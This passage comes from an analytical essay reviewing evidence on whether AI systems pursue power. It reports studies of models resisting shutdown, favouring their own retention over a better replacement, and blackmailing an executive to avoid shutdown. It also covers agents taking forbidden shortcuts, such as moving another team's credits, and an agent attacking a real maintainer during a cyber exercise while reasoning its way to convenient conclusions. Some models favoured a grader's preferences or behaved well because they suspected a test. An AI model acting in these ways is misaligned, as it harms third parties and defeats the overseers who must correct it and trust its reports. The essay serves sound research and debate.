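
Some experiments bear on this dispute. Researchers call interference with the measurement of reward wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other ways of exploiting a flawed reward. A coffee robot that earns a point per cup might deliver half-empty cups, which exploits a bad measure, or alter its own points total, which is wireheading. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simple agents were rewarded for relieving an internal need and could relieve it without doing their task. In both tasks tested, they took this shortcut and left the task unsolved,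 but they solved it when the shortcut carried a modest penalty. Solving the task was the optimal policy, so a better estimate of their rewards would have led them away from the shortcut. In Cohen's case, by contrast, the agent tampers because it has estimated its rewards correctly.

Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of knowledge itself, by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

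A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases, it tended to follow the grader's preference over the leadership's. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. Turner's example of the rubbish robot gives us no reason to expect that. The result doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake, and choosing the answer a grader prefers is very different from seizing control of the grader.

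### Accurate knowledge with the wrong goal

An agent can also end up with the wrong goal without thinking about reward. In a 2022 example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Such an agent can see the coin and avoid the obstacles, yet run straight past the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Thorstad mentions another agent, which learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful and then caused deforestation elsewhere.

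A more accurate model usually makes such an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. The running agent would fall into a pit near the start if it misjudged its jumps, and a better model would get it to the right-hand wall. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an exception, in which agents propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Reducing the agents' false beliefs about which targets were reachable made them less likely to favour bad ones, so it improved their goals as well as their competence.

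Cohen sees goal misgeneralisation as a failure to test hypotheses. If the coin moved to the left, a sensible agent would realise that its past rewards could have come from the coin or from the wall, try one and learn from the result. He therefore expects the problem to limit how capable an agent can become. His argument holds only if the agent still receives rewards after training. Without them, it could understand that its designers wanted it to get the coin and still have no reason to change its behaviour.

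Part of the problem is the training objective. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99 per cent of training levels. An agent that always runs right will succeed in at least 99 per cent of them, so training for the best average result does little to correct it. An alternative is to minimise the agent's worst regret, the largest amount by which it falls short of the best possible result in any level. The running agent falls short by the whole value of the coin in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training to reduce worst-case regret would strongly penalise its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proved that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises the average result, but not when training achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret. In tests in small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust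 than the standard method, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem requires.

The early examples showed that agents could learn the wrong goal, but didn't show which wrong goal to expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some learned to reach one object, and others learned to reach a second object afterwards. Brown and Young then put 108 agents in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

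The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they hadn't been trained on how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal, so reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences.

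These findings suggest that later training may not erase an unwanted goal from earlier training. They also offer some hope, because Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences quite accurately from their training history, using a model with only a few parameters. No one knows whether such predictions are possible for a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and many kinds of reward.

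Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to misgeneralisation that would lead a system to disempower humanity, and that mistakes become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. This is plausible for the coin, because designers can put it in different places until running right no longer works. The argument is less reassuring for a model that aims to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can earn as much reward as one that does what its developers want, however varied the training situations are, because the grader scores all of them.

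## What current AI systems do in tests

Researchers try to find out what a language model is aiming at by giving it tools and a task, leaving a forbidden or harmful route open, and watching what it does. These studies can inform the argument if they show whether a system took the harmful route because it was useful, or whether knowing about the harm stopped the system.

### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests AI agents on seven small office jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a team is about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent can scale back services or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can save a training run by disabling the controls that are about to shut it down. The prompts never suggested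 the shortcuts. The agents came across them in the files and tools they were using.

Ten models did every job three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
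|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls the job critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut give the cleanest evidence about the effect of usefulness, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helped. The agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Telling them the job was critical had no effect, so they seem to have responded to what the shortcut would achieve rather than to the urgency of the prompt.

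Even when the official route was blocked, the agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and they usually left the job unfinished. The overall figure of 5.1 per cent also includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The figure depends on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of these cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 runs in which the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of them, the agent had first opened the policy or another document that set out the limit, though this doesn't prove that the agent understood it. In 74, the agent had tried the official route first. One model, GLM-5.1, covered a shortfall by moving 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer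 later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and stopped.

When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the jobs with the two Gemini models and blocked the official route, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The samples were small and the harm at stake was minor. The study shows that some models will knowingly break a rule to finish a job, but not that they would seriously hurt anyone.

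### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested something closer to Russell's coffee robot. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

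As Thorstad points out, this isn't very surprising. The researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to expect that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers also told them in the prompt to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

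Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer still. They told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. The models also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which would have given an agent that wanted to survive more reason to resist. Much of the original resistance therefore looks like an attempt to follow two conflicting instructions.

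However, Chin (2026) notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them they would never run again. The models may have given some weight to their own survival, or they may have been imitating the many stories in their training data in which a machine fights for its life.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this is much evidence about whether a system would resist while causing a catastrophe. Nothing in the maths test did significant harm, it was one study of one task, and clearer instructions weakened the effect. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. That is true of the runs where the prompt asked for compliance, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted when it didn't. Those runs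 are relevant because people who deploy agents don't always tell them what to do if someone interrupts them.

### Recommending a successor

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is a poor test, because developers train models to say that they don't. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model's advice changed with the role it was given. They gave the model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether to switch. The replacement always had the better average. They asked twice, telling the model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the replacement.

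Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping an old system when it had the old system's role, but installing the new one when it had the new system's role. A model could reasonably decide that an improvement of one percentage point isn't worth switching for, but its decision should be the same in both roles. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models changed their recommendation to favour their own role more than 40 per cent of the time. Grok 4 Fast did this in 78 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 61 per cent, GPT-5.1 in 20 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than 4 per cent. The models often invented costs of switching in the old system's role and dismissed the same costs in the new system's role.

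This inconsistency could come from something other than a wish to survive. A model told "you are the deployed system" may take that as a cue to argue for that system, as a debater argues for an assigned side. Migliarini and colleagues partly checked this by asking the models to judge as outsiders. The verdicts the models gave as outsiders were closer to those they gave as the proposed replacement than to those they gave as the system in use, so the bias came mainly from resisting replacement. But a model playing a role could also resist more strongly as the system in use, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't reveal motives.

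In one version of the test, researchers told six models that the system in use was a known security risk, more likely than its replacement to write malicious or vulnerable code. The inconsistency appeared in 31 to 78 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. The rate was higher than in the ordinary test for three models and lower for the other three, so telling the models about a danger to users had no consistent effect on the bias.

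More reasoning lowered the rate, which for Qwen3-8B fell from 86 per cent with reasoning switched off to 42 per cent with it on. Some models noticed during the longer reasoning that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. When the test used real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with worse scores.

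### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

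The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and the details of the scenario all seemed to lead to blackmail. Chin emphasises that the researchers hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. The test still shows that models can find a harmful means and use it without anyone suggesting it. In their written reasoning, the models often described blackmail as the way to stay in operation or protect their assigned goal.

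It also shows that some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat anyway. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. These results fit Bensinger's picture of a genie that knows what people want and doesn't care, though they also fit a model playing the villain in a story. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test, which is evidence against the idea that the models behaved badly only because they realised the scenario was fictional.

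### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested several models on a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

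In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise, so it might not have known they were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models made a similar mistake. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration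 error had left them connected, and they broke into outside systems. If ignorance also explained what Mythos 5 did, better information should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this for AISI that replayed the episode in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue. The clarifications said, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

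Adding about four of the clarifications made Mythos 5 more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, either preparing a further step or carrying one out. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Facts about the victim stopped no attacks, but they would have stopped a system that gave enough weight to avoiding harm to people. A direct prohibition stopped most attacks. It still failed in 12 per cent of runs, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such a rule in the instructions, not in a summary of past work.

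Mythos 5 may not have taken the facts into account while it was acting. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that continued the attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. It took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

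They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks. If they are right, an AI system may not always first work out what is true and then pick the best plan. The coffee robot's goal doesn't affect its prediction that someone will switch it off, but Mythos 5's task seems to have affected what it concluded about the maintainer, at least while it was working on the task. It acted on a convenient conclusion even though it could give an accurate answer when asked.

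Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and did in three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each gave the model a permitted target and a tempting one outside the permitted scope.

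| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
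| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate means different things for different models. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable system that reasoned the same way might have tried. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its rate is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion.

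### Training that carries over

There is more encouraging evidence that developers can get a model to act on what it knows. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the training was about other people's decisions, the models' own misbehaviour on a separate test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits.

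Chin reports that training on documents about principles for AI behaviour and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

Some models had blackmailed people while calling it wrong, so knowledge alone hadn't been enough to stop them, as the argument's third premise says. But practice in explaining why one choice is better than another apparently made the models more likely to apply the same considerations to their own choices. Loosemore might see this as support for his view that a system can use the same concepts for its goals and its knowledge. It at least counts against the idea that developers can only suppress bad behaviours one at a time.

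It is less clear how far the effect reaches. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The July incident may be an example. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't check this without details of the training. A fictional dilemma is more like an ethics question than like hours of failed attempts at a cybersecurity exercise. Chin also lists problems Anthropic found in later tests of agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

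### Evidence about motives

An agent can take a harmful route because it has worked out that the route serves its goal. It can also do so from habit, as when GPT-OSS-20B fetched a useless key in the maze experiment, or because it has misunderstood its instructions or is playing a role. A model's stated reasons are some evidence of why it acted, but they may be incomplete or wrong. In 78 of the 83 confirmed shortcuts in the office jobs, the agent's text connected the shortcut with its task.

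Varying how useful a harmful act is gives better evidence of why a model does it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared a permitted shortcut that helped with one that didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the model knew about its victim, but not how useful the attack was. A study could vary both by placing some agents where attacking the maintainer would solve the exercise and others where it would achieve nothing, and telling half of each group that the maintainer was real. If the attacks stopped when they were useless but not when agents were told the maintainer was real, that would be strong evidence that the agents treated the attack as a means and gave the victim little weight.

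Even that result wouldn't reveal the agents' final goals. A model might attack to finish the task, or to get the score it expects a grader to give for finishing. Researchers might eventually be able to tell which by reading goals from a network's internal activity, but so far they have had only partial success, with small models in mazes.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of final goals, whereas these experiments tested how systems did particular tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results don't establish convergence. The seven jobs had different aims, and shortcuts involving money, access or staying in operation were useful for several of them, so the results are consistent with the thesis but are only a weak test of it.

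### Tests without real power

Nothing in these experiments would have given a system lasting control over anything important. The systems could gain only a few hundred credits, some more time before a shutdown or the answer to an exercise. The tests support the first of Thorstad's three claims and offer some evidence for the second, that agents would pursue power, but they provide almost no evidence about whether agents would go as far as disempowering humanity.

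With larger opportunities to cause harm, a system could behave better or worse than it does in tests. It might break a small rule about credits but refuse to do anything that would kill people, as many humans would. Or, as Carlsmith's account allows, it might behave well only because it expects to fail, in which case its restraint would be weak evidence about what it would do with a better chance. The models that held back from AISI's simulated attacks because of practical obstacles are a small-scale example of this problem.

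Records of systems at work are less artificial, but they don't contain opportunities of that size either. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and testing, for signs that a model had reached the internet and misused it. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Severe cases therefore seem to have been very rare in those transcripts, but in most of the transcripts the model had no internet access and so no chance to do this kind of harm.

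Testing also gets harder as models get better at understanding their situation. Across 1,680 runs of the office jobs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases of a model mentioning that it might be in a test. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." A scenario that offered a model control of a bank or a power grid would be much easier to recognise as a test, because nobody is likely to offer that control in earnest. A model with an accurate picture of how developers work could recognise this and behave well only because it was being tested.

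Evaluators can learn more easily from harmful behaviour in a simulation than from good behaviour, although a model that correctly believes nobody is real may do things it wouldn't do otherwise. But Mythos 5 mistakenly expressed that belief about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.
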